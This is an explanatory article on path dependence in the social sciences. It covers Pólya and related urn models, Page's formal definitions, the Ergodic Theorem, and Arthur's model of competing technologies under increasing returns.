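# Path dependence: formal definitions, measurement, and lock-in over the long run

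## What path dependence means and the basic ideas needed to define it

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the course of events that led up to it, and not only on present conditions. Economists, political scientists, sociologists and historians use the idea to explain why some arrangements outlast the circumstances that produced them, and why similar starting points can lead to different ends. Railway gauge is a standard example. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* traces the gauge of more than half the world's railway routes (4 feet 8½ inches) to George Stephenson, a British engineer who had worked with that width on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. Engineers have mostly favoured broader gauges, and this one owes its dominance to the history of its use rather than to technical merit.

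The word "depends" covers several different claims, however, and two simple random processes help to separate them.

### Coin tosses and the Pólya urn

If you toss a fair coin repeatedly, the first few tosses can push the share of heads well away from one half. But no toss changes the odds on the next one, and over a long run the share approaches one half. Anyone who repeats the experiment gets the same long-run share.

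Suppose an urn holds one maroon ball and one brown ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back, add another ball of the same colour, and repeat this indefinitely. The mathematician George Pólya introduced this process, now known as the Pólya urn, as a model of the spread of infectious disease, among other things (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*).

The first draw is equally likely to be maroon or brown. If it is maroon, the urn then holds two maroon balls and one brown, so the chance of maroon on the next draw rises to 2/3. The chance of two maroon draws in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two brown draws is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each, whereas two coin tosses give one head and one tail half the time. After n draws, any particular sequence with k maroon draws has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!)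 such sequences. The product of these is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. So after 100 draws every count of maroon from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the count falls from 40 to 60 about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for the number of heads in 100 coin tosses.

The maroon share settles down in each run of the urn, and each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. If half the balls are maroon, adding a maroon ball raises the share by about 4.5 percentage points when the urn holds ten balls, and by 0.05 points when it holds a thousand. But nothing pulls the share back towards one half. Suppose the urn holds N balls and a share x of them are maroon. A maroon draw, which has probability x, raises the share by (1 − x)/(N + 1). A brown draw, which has probability 1 − x, lowers it by x/(N + 1). The expected change is therefore zero. With the coin, by contrast, a share of heads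 above one half falls on average with the next toss. Pemantle gives the general result that the maroon share converges with probability one, and that its limit is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One run may end up near 10 per cent maroon and the next near 63 per cent, solely because the draws differed.

### Where the term came from

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, brought the idea to wide attention. In their memoir of him, *Paul Allen David*, Guinnane and Wright (2023) place the start at the 1984 meeting of the American Economic Association, in a session meant to make the case for economic history. David presented ideas he had been discussing with W. Brian Arthur and other Stanford colleagues, and built his talk around the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. The published version, *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985), describes a path-dependent sequence of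 economic changes as one in which events far in the past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. David likened the spread of a keyboard to draws from a generalised Pólya urn.

Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, is a working paper that presents a mathematical model of technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. According to his web page, *W. Brian Arthur*, four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, and it has since been cited more than 12,000 times.

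The idea spread from technologies to conventions, organisations and institutions, an extension that David (1994) argued for in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, and others applied it to law, health policy and the location of cities. Its meaning loosened as it spread. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, found authors moving between a broad sense and a narrow one, often without telling the reader which they meant. In the broad sense, which Pierson takes from William Sewell, what happened earlier affects what can happen later. For example, a group that has organised 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if the figure used to be 100 per cent than if it used to be 10, a case Pierson borrows from Andrew Abbott. In the narrow sense, which comes from Margaret Levi, the costs of turning back are very high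 once a country or region has started down a track. Pierson chose the narrow sense because the broad one may amount to no more than saying that "history matters".

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, made the same complaint more sharply. He thought the term had become a trendy way to say that history matters and no longer helped with analysis. It is hard to think of a social process that the past does not affect, so that claim rules out very little. Page therefore proposed a set of formal definitions, which use a few basic terms from probability theory.

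### The basic concepts

A *stochastic process* is a sequence of outcomes in which each outcome has some probability, possibly depending on earlier outcomes. Coin tosses and urn draws are examples. The textbook *Finite Markov Chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (Pal and Mesikepp, 2025) gives the example of a walker who moves around a ring of six points, flipping a coin at each step to choose between clockwise and counter-clockwise.

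The *history* of a process at a given moment is the ordered record of everything that has happened up to then. After three draws from the urn, the history might be maroon, brown, maroon. Page also counts outside factors that affect the outcomes as part of the history, but his urns have none, so their history consists only of past draws.

A *state* is a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to what happens next. In Page's example, two parties take turns at the top of the ballot. Knowing which party headed the last ballot is enough to predict which will head the next, so a century of elections reduces to two possible states. In the Pólya urn, the state is the number of maroon balls and the number of brown balls. Once these are known, a list of the earlier draws does not improve a forecast of the next one.

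A *Markov process* is a process whose next step depends only on its present state. When Pal and Mesikepp's walker is at point 5, it moves to 4 or 6 with equal probability, regardless of where it was before. Its earlier steps still matter, because they brought it to point 5.

Past events can affect the future only through something that exists now, such as a stock of track, a habit or a law. It is therefore more useful to ask whether different pasts leave different states, and whether the difference lasts, than to contrast the path of events with current conditions, as the everyday definition does. Any process can be turned into a Markov process by defining its state as its entire history, but this makes the distinction between path and state empty. Page avoids this by requiring a finite and fixed list of states. The Pólya urn has no such list, because the number of balls grows without limit.

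*Equilibrium* here means the long-run distribution over outcomes to which a process settles. The outcomes themselves can keep changing, as with the two parties on the ballot, whose equilibrium is half the ballots each. Page deliberately chose this broad sense to include processes that settle into a repeating cycle. Every run of the coin has the same equilibrium, whereas the equilibrium of the Pólya urn differs between runs.

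An *ergodic process* reaches the same long-run distribution whatever its early history. In another of Page's examples, one of two parties, D and R, holds office and keeps it each round with probability 2/3. If D starts in office, the chance that D holds office is 2/3 after one round, 5/9 after two and 14/27 after three. If R starts, the chances for D are 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27. The gap between the two cases shrinks to a third of its size every round and both chances approach one half, so the party in office now affects who governs next round but not the long-run distribution.

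This result holds generally for Markov processes that meet three conditions: there are finitely many states, the probabilities of moving between them never change, and it is possible, however unlikely, to get from any state to any other. By the Ergodic Theorem, such a process has exactly one equilibrium. Page calls the theorem neglected in historical analysis. Anyone who claims that an early event changed the long run has to show which condition fails.

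Usage of "ergodic" varies a little. Page uses it for the condition that every state is reachable from every other, whereas David and Arthur use it for the long-run result. Arthur compares two runs of the same market that differ only in their "small events", meaning events too fine for the observer's model to capture. He calls the outcome ergodic if the gap between the two market shares goes to zero with probability one. Coin tossing is ergodic by this definition, but the Pólya urn is not, since the final shares of maroon in two independent runs differ by one third on average.

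An *absorbing state* is one that a process cannot leave once it has entered. Page represents a cascade of imitation with an urn that again holds one maroon ball and one brown ball, and each drawn ball goes back in. Once the same colour is drawn three times in a row, someone removes the ball of the other colour, so every later draw gives the same colour. Until then, each draw is like a fair coin toss, and this takes seven draws on average. "Only maroon" and "only brown" are both absorbing states. They are equally likely at the start, and the early draws determine which one the process enters.

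Early events can have permanent effects through absorbing states, but also without them. In the Pólya urn, which has no absorbing states, a brown draw is always possible because the urn always contains at least one brown ball, yet the share of brown still converges to a value determined by the draws. Pemantle remarks that economists call this random limit "lock-in". The word also naturally describes the cascade urn, where leaving the path has become strictly impossible.

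### Four characterisations

With these terms in hand, it is possible to state the main accounts of path dependence in the social sciences. They rest on four properties:

- The process is highly sensitive to events that take place early in the sequence.
- Those early events are contingent, in the sense that nothing earlier explains them.
- Once under way, the process shows inertia: it tends to keep moving towards the outcome it has begun to approach.
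- Early events select which of several possible equilibria the process reaches.

James Mahoney, writing on historical sociology in 2000, requires all three of sensitivity, contingency and inertia for path dependence. A commentary, *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), reproduces the key passages. Pierson's account centres on selection among equilibria, which he illustrates with the Pólya urn. Bramson's *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) compares the two accounts and agrees with Pierson that a system should count as path independent if only one equilibrium-like outcome is possible.

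In many familiar cases all four properties occur together, which is probably why authors have moved so easily from one to another. But one can occur without another. An urn that has held only maroon balls from the beginning has perfect inertia, but no other history was ever possible. In the example of the two parties, D may owe its first term to pure accident, but the effect lasts only a few rounds, so there is contingency without lasting selection. Or suppose that a planner, for reasons everyone understands, removes the brown ball from a two-ball urn. This early choice selects one of two possible equilibria, but not by accident.

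Other authors often use the Pólya urn as their model of path dependence, but whether Mahoney's definition covers it depends on whether one looks at the share of maroon balls or at the individual draws. Chance governs the early draws and they have great influence, as he requires. The share of maroon then holds steady, which looks like inertia. But Mahoney also expects the later sequence to be relatively deterministic, and in a run that has settled at 50 per cent maroon, the colour of the next ball is as uncertain as it was at the start.

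A claim that a technology, an institution or a set of values is path dependent raises three questions. The first is which of these properties it asserts, since evidence for inertia, for example, does not show that another outcome was ever possible. The second is how to measure the property, which is difficult because history usually runs only once and a claim about several equilibria concerns what other runs would have produced. Bramson proposes separating whether and how much a process is path dependent from why and how it became so, and he thinks the first can be answered without a theory of the mechanism. The third question is what the claim implies for lock-in. Having several equilibria does not imply lock-in, since it may be easy to move the process between them, and a process that nobody can move may never have had an alternative.

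## Dependence on past events and on their order

Page builds his framework on one equation. A process produces an outcome in each period, and the next outcome is

xₜ₊₁ = Gₜ(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the history so far, and Gₜ, the outcome function, turns that history into the next outcome. The function may return a single outcome or probabilities for several outcomes, so history can matter just by making some outcomes more likely than others. The subscript on G allows the function to change over time. In an *independent* process, such as coin tossing, the next outcome does not depend on the history. Page's other categories differ in how much of the history the function uses and in whether the history's effect lasts.

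### The next outcome and the long run

In an *outcome-dependent* process, the outcome in a period depends on earlier outcomes or on the date. In an *equilibrium-dependent* process, the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on earlier outcomes. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, because if two histories lead to different long-run distributions, the outcome probabilities must differ in at least some long-run periods.

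A process can be outcome-dependent even if its long run doesn't depend on early events. Page's Balancing urn is an example. Like the Pólya urn, it starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, but after each draw we add a ball of the opposite colour. A maroon first draw lowers the chance of maroon on the second draw to 1/3, and a brown one raises it to 2/3, so the process is outcome-dependent. Suppose the urn holds N balls, a share x of them maroon. The expected change in the share at the next draw is (1 − 2x)/(N + 1), which is negative when x is above one half and positive when it is below. With 60 maroon balls out of 100, the share falls by about 0.2 percentage points on average. The share therefore drifts back towards one half in every run, and its long-run value is the same whatever the early draws were.

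Page gives two historical parallels. In some parts of early Stuart England, eligible men took turns in elected office, so who served next depended on who had served before, yet over time each man held office about equally often. The westward expansion of the United States may have been similar. Whether farmers, ranchers, trappers or gold-seekers went first affected which regions filled up in the early 1850s, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike.

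According to *Conference on Path Dependence*, the report of a 2010 meeting at the University of Minnesota, most authors who write about path dependence mean equilibrium dependence. Evidence that one period affected the next is therefore not enough to establish path dependence in this sense.

The long run can also be extremely far off. Pemantle describes an urn, studied by Bernard Friedman, in which each draw adds α balls of the drawn colour and β balls of the other. David Freedman proved that the share goes to one half with probability one whenever α > β > 0. This holds even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, a result that Pemantle says many people find counterintuitive. The expected change in the share is β(1 − 2x)/(N + α + β), so any positive β pulls the share towards one half, but with α = 1,000 and β = 1 the pull is tiny. If the urn starts with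 one maroon and one brown ball and the first draw is maroon, it then holds 1,001 maroon balls and 2 brown ones, and after a million draws the expected share of maroon is still about 98.5 per cent. By definition this urn is not equilibrium-dependent, but the effect of the first draw would outlast any practical period of observation.

### States, sets and sequences

Page next asks which features of the history the outcome function uses. He distinguishes three main types.

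A process is *state-dependent* if we can sort all possible histories into a finite number of states, and the next outcome depends only on the current state. Suppose a central bank sets its interest rate by a fixed rule based only on current inflation. Past events then affect the interest rate only through their effect on current inflation, so two histories that end in the same inflation rate produce the same interest rate.

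A process is *phat-dependent* if the next outcome depends on how many times each event has happened but not on the order of events. Page chose the word partly because it is an anagram of "path". In his example, jurors announce their opinions one after another. If each juror considers only how many earlier jurors said "guilty" and how many said "not guilty", the process is phat-dependent.

A process is *path-dependent* if the next outcome can depend on both which events occurred and their order, as when jurors give special weight to whoever spoke first. It is *strong path-dependent* if any two different histories give different probabilities for the next outcome.

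The Pólya urn is the standard model of path dependence, but by these definitions it is only phat-dependent. Suppose the urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, and three of the first four draws are maroon. If the brown ball comes last, the probability of the sequence is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If it comes first, the probability is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. The denominators are always 2, 3, 4 and 5 because the urn gains one ball after each draw, and the three maroon draws always contribute the numerators 1, 2 and 3. All four orders are therefore equally likely, and each leaves four maroon balls and two brown ones, so the chance of maroon on the fifth draw is always 2/3.

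The calculation shows that every order of the same draws is equally likely and that every order leaves the same urn. Only the second fact makes the process phat-dependent. The Balancing urn is also phat-dependent, but its orders are not equally likely. Maroon, maroon, brown has probability 1/8, while maroon, brown, maroon has probability 1/6. Mathematicians call the equal likelihood in the Pólya urn exchangeability. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti that Pemantle applies to the urn, once we fix the limiting share, the draws behave exactly like independent tosses of a coin with that bias. Anyone who sees only the colours drawn from one urn therefore cannot tell it from a coin whose bias was set before the first toss, and a thousand urns would look like a thousand coins with biases picked at random. Telling them apart would require an intervention, such as swapping the colours of the first few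 balls and seeing whether the later draws change.

Page gives other urns in which order does matter. The table compares them with the urns above.

| Urn | What we add after each draw | What the next draw depends on | Long-run share of maroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | One ball of the other colour | Tally of past draws | One half |
| Pólya | One ball of the drawn colour | Tally of past draws | Any value from 0 to 1 |
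| Biased Pólya (starts with 1 maroon, 2 brown) | After maroon, one ball of each colour; after brown in round t, 2t brown balls | Order of past draws | 0 |
| Doubling | In round t, 2ᵗ⁻¹ balls of the drawn colour | Entire sequence | Never settles |
| Burden of History | One ball of the drawn colour, and enough others to double the balls already added for each earlier draw | Entire sequence | Any value from 0 to 1 |

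In the biased Pólya urn, three rounds can produce two maroon draws and one brown. If brown comes first, the urn ends up with 3 maroon balls and 6 brown, so the chance of brown on the next draw is 67 per cent. If brown comes last, the urn holds 3 maroon and 10 brown, and the chance is 77 per cent. The order of the draws therefore affects the next draw even when the tally is the same. Brown eventually takes over in every run, so an order-dependent process can still have a single equilibrium. Drawing either colour also makes that colour more likely next time, and this urn is one of the cases Page uses to show that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for equilibrium dependence.

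The Doubling urn is strong path-dependent. After the draws maroon, brown, maroon, maroon, brown, it holds 14 maroon balls and 19 brown. The five rounds added 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 balls, and exactly one combination of these numbers adds up to each total from 0 to 31. The 13 maroon balls added can only be 1 + 4 + 8, so maroon came up in rounds one, three and four. Anyone who counts the balls can therefore work out the order of the draws. Each round almost doubles the number of balls, so the share of maroon keeps changing sharply and does not reach an equilibrium.

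In the Burden of History urn, the share of maroon balls converges to a limit that depends on every draw and its order. As the draws accumulate, the first comes to account for half of all the added balls, the second for a quarter, the third for an eighth, and so on. The final share of maroon therefore lies between 1/2 and 3/4 if the run begins with maroon and then brown, and between 1/4 and 1/2 if it begins with brown and then maroon. In the Pólya urn, these two openings lead to the same distribution of final shares, and a run that begins with a maroon draw still ends up less than half maroon one time in four. Page thinks many scholars have something like the Burden of History in mind when they speak of path dependence, because they assume that early choices grow more important over time.

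Page considers a government that approves or rejects projects one at a time, where each approved project raises or lowers the value of later ones. If the size of these effects is fixed, the next decision depends only on which projects already exist, so the process is at most phat-dependent. Order matters only if the effects grow or fade with time, as might happen if smaller institutions grow up around an old one and increase people's attachment to it. A historian who says that the order of reforms mattered therefore needs to identify a mechanism of this kind, not just show that each reform affected later ones.

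All these definitions treat past outcomes as fixed. *Revised-Path Dependence* (Bednar, Page and Toole, 2012) lets a current outcome change a past one, or change how people interpret it. The 2010 conference report gives the example of a government bureau that replaces its technology to match that of a newly created agency. In the simplest version of the model, each period's outcome overwrites one past outcome chosen at random, and eventually all the outcomes are identical. The paper then defines a general class of processes that includes this one, coin tossing and the Pólya urn. Apart from knife-edge cases, every process in the class ends either with only one type of outcome or with all types equally likely. The Pólya urn, the most familiar model of path dependence, is one of the knife-edge cases because it can settle at any share. Friedman's urn shows a similar sensitivity, since adding a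 single ball of the opposite colour with each draw is enough to remove the random limit.

### Early events, recent events and chaos

Outcomes may also depend on only part of a process's history. A process is *early path-dependent* if every outcome after some period T depends only on the history up to T. The three-in-a-row cascade is one example, and a more extreme one is the Founder urn, where we draw one ball and remove the other, so that every later draw repeats the first. A process is *recent path-dependent* if only the last few periods matter. In Page's Forgetting urn, each draw adds a ball of the same colour, which we remove after K rounds. With K = 2, the chance of maroon is 3/4 after two maroon draws, 1/2 after one of each and 1/4 after two brown ones. Page points out that most accounts of path dependence emphasise early decisions, although many empirical studies find that recent events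 matter.

The two categories can overlap. Page describes an urn with five maroon and five brown balls, numbered from one to ten. Each round we draw a ball, put it back, add another of the same colour with the next number, and remove the ball with the lowest number. Each new ball takes part in only ten draws, so the process has a short memory. But eventually all ten balls have the same colour by chance, and the lost colour can never return. This cannot happen in the Forgetting urn, because the original maroon and brown balls always stay in. An event can therefore have lasting effects even when the mechanism has a short memory.

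Early path dependence is easy to confuse with sensitivity to initial conditions, an idea from chaos theory. A chaotic system is deterministic, so the same starting point always gives the same trajectory, but a tiny change in the starting point makes a large difference later. One example is the sequence produced by repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and keeping only the part after the decimal point. Two starting numbers that differ by 0.0001 differ by about 0.1 after ten steps, and soon afterwards the two sequences have no visible similarity. Yet for almost every starting number, the sequence spreads evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, so extreme sensitivity of the trajectory does not imply that the long-run distribution depends on the starting point.

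In early path dependence, random outcomes during the process change the odds of later ones. Every run of the Pólya urn has the same initial conditions, yet the runs end differently. Page's non-mathematical example is the common law. Courts generally follow precedent but sometimes overturn it, so early decisions influence later law without determining it.

Authors still conflate these ideas. *Path-Explosive Behaviour in Economic Time Series* (2026) describes path dependence as a long-run trajectory that depends on initial conditions and the sequence of early events, beyond current state variables and transition probabilities, and then cites Arthur's urn models. But in the basic Pólya urn, the initial conditions are always the same, the sequence of draws matters only through the tally, and the current contents and the rule for adding balls predict the future as well as the full history would.

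### When history can affect the long run

The Ergodic Theorem rules out equilibrium dependence in any process with finitely many states, fixed transition rules and a route from every state to every other.

If a process has finitely many states, fixed rules, and a route between any two states, the long-run share of time it spends in each state does not depend on where it starts. To see why, take two copies of the process that start in different states. In each period, toss a coin for each copy, and let the copy move on heads and wait on tails. Waiting slows the copies down but does not change the long-run share of time they spend in each state. While one copy waits, the other can reach it in at most N − 1 steps, where N is the number of states. Let p be the smallest chance, over all pairs of positions, that the copies meet within that many steps. Because the number of pairs is finite, p is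 greater than zero, and because the rules never change, p is the same for every later stretch of N − 1 steps. The chance that the copies still have not met after k stretches is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once they meet, we can let them move together from then on, so their different starting states no longer matter.

The argument uses each condition, and it follows, in Page's restatement of the theorem, that equilibrium dependence requires a changing process, a big space or divergent paths.

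In a *changing process*, the rules differ from one period to another. Page gives the example of voters who move between conservative, liberal and independent, with each voter's chance of moving depending on what the other voters currently think. He also suggests that a "lever point" in history is a moment when an outcome changes the outcome function. Page accepts that allowing past outcomes to change the rules in effect assumes path dependence.

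A *big space* has unlimited states. In the Pólya urn, for example, the chance that two urns with different contents will later have the same contents shrinks as more balls are added.

*Divergent paths* exist when some states cannot be reached from others, as in the cascade and Founder urns. Page warns that this is harder to establish than it sounds, because it requires showing that no sequence of steps, however improbable, leads from one state to the other.

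These conditions are necessary, but none of them is sufficient. The Balancing urn has unlimited states, and every run still goes to one half. Even when the equilibrium is unique, history can matter over periods we care about. Suppose an institution can take one of two forms and switches with probability 1/1,000 each year. All the conditions of the theorem hold, so in the long run each form is equally likely whatever the starting point. But the effect of the starting point halves only every 346 years, and two-thirds of it remains after two centuries. Page similarly points out that with a large set of states, reaching equilibrium may take so long that the equilibrium is useless as a prediction. The theorem does not give a time scale, so a claim about the long run should include one.

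### Relabelling histories as states

The main objection to the scheme is that the difference between path and state depends on how we describe the process. If the whole history counts as the state, every process is state-dependent and none is path-dependent. Page grants that this is true "in some trivial sense", but replies that the states must form a finite and fixed set. Complete histories do not, because their number grows every period.

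This blocks the trivial relabelling, but the modeller still has to make choices, such as whether to treat a large number as infinite. If we stop adding balls to the Pólya urn once it holds 1,000, there are just under half a million possible combinations of maroon and brown, and the urn becomes state-dependent by Page's definition. The long-run share still depends on the early draws, because an urn that has filled up with one mixture can never reach another. The cap therefore changes the process's type (and moves it from a big space to divergent paths), but the process remains equilibrium dependent. Since real systems are all finite in some respect, this suggests that equilibrium dependence is a more robust property than the label "phat" or "state".

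Whether order matters also depends on what the modeller records. In the biased Pólya urn, order matters if we record only how many times each colour has been drawn. If we count the balls in the urn instead, their proportions give the exact probability of the next draw, and the order of past draws adds no information. *A Note on Inferential Decisions, Errors and Path-Dependency* (2025) defines path independence relative to a chosen set of state variables. The outcome must depend only on the current state, whenever and however the system reached it. Any dependence on more than the current state is then a sign that the chosen model is deficient. On this view, a finding that the path matters may only mean that the analyst has left out a variable such as accumulated capital, trained staff or legal precedent. The finding can still be useful, since the missing variable may be hard to observe, but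 the more interesting question becomes what carries the path's effects into the present.

The *Note* also separates dependence on past states and past data from dependence on the mere passage of time, and questions whether the latter is real path dependence. Page's definition of outcome dependence includes dependence on time, so a shop that sells more ice cream every July would count as outcome-dependent even if no sale influenced another. This is one more reason to give more weight to his definition of equilibrium dependence.

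### Systems whose options change

The other half of Page's reply, that the states must be fixed, is hard to apply to technology and culture, where new options appear and old ones vanish. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh (2023) illustrate this with word processors. The possible ways to arrange the letters on a keyboard are fixed, so it makes sense to ask whether the share of QWERTY users always converges to the same value. But nobody will go back to Word 2.0, and nobody can list the versions that will exist in thirty years. Such a system never settles into a stable distribution. David had defined path-dependent processes as all those that do not converge to a unique equilibrium regardless of their history, so every system of this sort would count as path-dependent, and the term would no longer distinguish among them.

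One approach describes a system by two kinds of variables. *Uni-directional* variables, such as the general state of technology, move one way on average, although chance may reverse them briefly. *Multi-directional* variables, such as the share of people who use a certain keyboard, can go up or down depending on their current value. In this approach, the system is like a ball rolling through a landscape while random events jostle it. The landscape slopes downwards along the uni-directional variable, and valleys may run along the slope. A valley exists where the system tends to return after a small deviation, for example because most people want to use the keyboard that others use.

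A *maximum-likelihood path* is the most likely development from a given starting point, and it follows the bottom of a valley. The *realised path* is the development that actually occurs, and it wanders around the maximum-likelihood path. Under this definition, a system is path-dependent if two or more maximum-likelihood paths exist during the period under study. Path dependence can thus be temporary. As technology advances, a valley may flatten out, merge with another or split in two, and new valleys may open. With video recorders, for instance, each new recording system created another possible standard on which users could converge.

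The ball's route may also change the landscape. Brenner and zu Jeddeloh introduce the term *path-furrowing* for cases in which a system becomes less likely to leave a path the longer it stays there. They compare video cassettes with electric cars. If most owners of video recorders had suddenly switched from one cassette format to the other, the new format would have been attractive at once, since people could swap tapes with the majority. But if 90 per cent of drivers switched to electric engines in a single day, the charging network would still be missing, and many would have a reason to switch back. Building the network would become profitable only if some drivers kept using electric cars for long enough, perhaps with the help of subsidies. The stability of a cassette format depends on how many people use it, while that of electric cars also depends on how long people have used them.

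This extension covers cases that Page's fixed states exclude, but it is less precise. The authors concede that a single landscape for both kinds of variable exists only under special conditions, and they use it mainly as a metaphor. They leave the analyst to decide which events belong to the system and which come from outside, and they do not apply the scheme to a data set.

Brenner and zu Jeddeloh's definition also classifies the simplest examples differently from Page's. In the Pólya urn, the expected change in the share is zero everywhere, so the landscape is flat, with no valleys and hence no maximum-likelihood paths. Under their definition, the urn therefore does not seem to be path-dependent, although its long-run share depends entirely on its history. By contrast, the example of two parties that each keep office with probability 2/3 has two paths, because the incumbent is most likely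 to stay from either starting point. It counts as path-dependent because Brenner and zu Jeddeloh deliberately include systems that can easily switch between paths, even though, by the Ergodic Theorem, it has a single equilibrium and the first election has no lasting effect.

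## Selection among several equilibria

When a process has more than one possible equilibrium, its rules and starting conditions may not determine which one it reaches, and early events can decide the outcome. In Arthur's example, cars arrive on an island at about the same time, and drivers have no initial preference for either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more people use it. Drivers use both sides at first, but once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else follows. Something as minor as a dog running into the road might make the difference. Knowing the drivers' preferences lets us predict that they will all end up on the same side, but not which side. The economist Alfred Marshall had met the same difficulty with firms whose costs fall as they grow. One firm will take the market, but which one depends on who gets a good start. Arthur dealt with this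 problem by modeling adopters as they arrive, one at a time.

### Two technologies and a random queue

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Each adopter has to choose on arrival, because their old equipment has just worn out. They know what each technology offers at that moment, take the better one and keep it. There are two equally common types of adopter. R-adopters naturally prefer A and S-adopters naturally prefer B, but both value a technology more if more people have already adopted it. These payoffs fit the model:

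| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | 10 + number of earlier A adopters | 7.5 + number of earlier B adopters |
| S-adopter | 6 + number of earlier A adopters | 10.5 + number of earlier B adopters |

Each adopter's choice now depends on their type and on A's lead, the number of A adopters minus the number of B adopters. An S-adopter initially prefers B by 4.5 points, so they switch to A once A leads by 5 or more. An R-adopter initially prefers A by 2.5 points, so they switch to B once B leads by 3 or more. Between these limits, each R-adopter raises A's lead by one and each S-adopter lowers it by one, so the lead moves like heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. Once it reaches a limit, every later adopter chooses the leading technology and extends its lead.

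Suppose the first five arrivals are S, R, S, S, S. A's lead goes from 0 to −1, 0, −1, −2 and −3, leaving one adopter of A and four of B. The next R-adopter gets 10 + 1 = 11 from A and 7.5 + 4 = 11.5 from B, so they choose B, as does everyone after them.

If a queue of five R-adopters and three S-adopters begins with the R-adopters, all eight people adopt A. If the S-adopters come first, all eight adopt B. The order of arrival can therefore reverse the outcome even when the people and their preferences stay the same. Yet each new choice depends on the earlier choices only through their tally, so nine states are enough to describe the process, one for each lead from −3 to 5. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats it as a Markov process with two absorbing states.

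Until A's lead reaches a limit, it is as likely to rise as to fall, so its expected value stays at zero. The contest ends with A ahead by 5 or B ahead by 3. If A wins with probability q, then 5q − 3(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 3/8. The contest lasts 15 adopters on average. A's chance increases with the strength of the R-adopters' preference for A, because B then needs a larger lead to win them over. (Arthur's working paper and the Markov version both print a formula for this case that in effect gives B's chance instead of A's.) A's chance also rises, from 37.5 to 73 per cent, if 60 per cent of arrivals are R-adopters instead of half.

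A head start of one adopter would raise A's chance from 3/8 to 4/8, but winning over one customer later achieves nothing. When A leads by 5, an S-adopter's payoff from A is only half a point higher than from B, so a small subsidy for B would still change their mind. When A leads by 100, the gap is 95.5 points. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep two such technologies in balance, such as road and rail, has little room for error. A small subsidy doesn't revive the one that has fallen behind, and a large one drives out the other.

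The result changes if adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when each new hydroelectric dam has to use a worse site. Suppose each earlier adopter subtracts a point from a technology's payoff instead of adding one. R-adopters then switch to B when A leads by 3, and S-adopters switch to A when B leads by 5, so A's lead always stays between −5 and 3. After 1,000 adopters, A's share lies between 49.75 and 50.15 per cent, whatever order they arrived in. If adoption has no effect on payoffs, the lead can grow without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of the number of adopters, so A's share again approaches one half.

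Arthur also showed that a market can settle on the worse technology, but this can happen without path dependence. Suppose all adopters are of the same type, and technology A is worth 10 points to an adopter plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, while B is worth 8 points plus 0.3 for each. The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the second person, and nobody tries B. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 20 points to the next adopter, whereas B would have been worth 38 if those hundred people had chosen it. Chance plays no part, so every rerun would end the same way.

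Arthur points out that if the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. Roedenbeck and Nothnagel (2008), in *Rethinking Lock-in and Locking*, replaced the model's two types of adopter with adopters whose preferences follow a bell curve, so that most lean only slightly to one side. They switched off the increasing returns at various points in their simulations and concluded that there is no lock-in unless some stabilising returns continue. With such varied adopters, the chance that the next person takes A rises gradually with A's success so far, with no sharp limit at which everybody makes the same choice.

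### Urn functions

A more general model uses an *urn function* f, where f(x) is the probability that the next ball we add is maroon when the share of maroon balls is x. For coin tosses, f(x) is always 1/2. For the Pólya urn, f(x) = x, and for the Balancing urn, f(x) = 1 − x.

By the calculation used earlier for the Pólya urn, when the urn holds N balls and the current share is x, the expected change in the share is (f(x) − x)/(N + 1). The share therefore tends to rise where the graph of f is above the diagonal line f(x) = x and to fall where it is below. It can settle only where the graph meets the diagonal, at a *fixed point* of f.

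Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that for any continuous urn function f the share converges to a fixed point with probability one. If f also lies strictly between 0 and 1, so that neither colour ever becomes impossible, a fixed point has a positive chance of being the limit where the slope of f is less than 1 and no chance where it is greater than 1. When the slope is below 1, the curve lies below the diagonal just above the fixed point, so a share that drifts slightly upward falls back, whereas a slope above 1 carries it further away. Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski extended the theory to more than two options and to functions that change as the urn grows.

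An S-shaped curve can cross the diagonal three times. The curve is steeper than the diagonal at the middle crossing, so the share moves away from it and toward one of the two outer crossings. Early draws move the share most, so they have the most influence on which of these two equilibria it reaches.

Such a curve can arise from quite ordinary behaviour. In a model that Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews, each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. With probability p the customer follows the majority of the three, and otherwise does the opposite. If a share x of earlier customers bought A, the chance that at least two of the three did so is 3x² − 2x³. The urn function is therefore

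f(x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)(3x² − 2x³)

The slope at x = 1/2 is 1.5 × (2p − 1), which is greater than 1 when p is greater than 5/6. If customers follow the majority 80 per cent of the time, the market ends up evenly split in every run. If they do so 90 per cent of the time, A ends up with about 85 per cent or about 15 per cent of the market, so this modest change in behaviour creates path dependence. The minority product survives because one customer in ten still goes against the majority.

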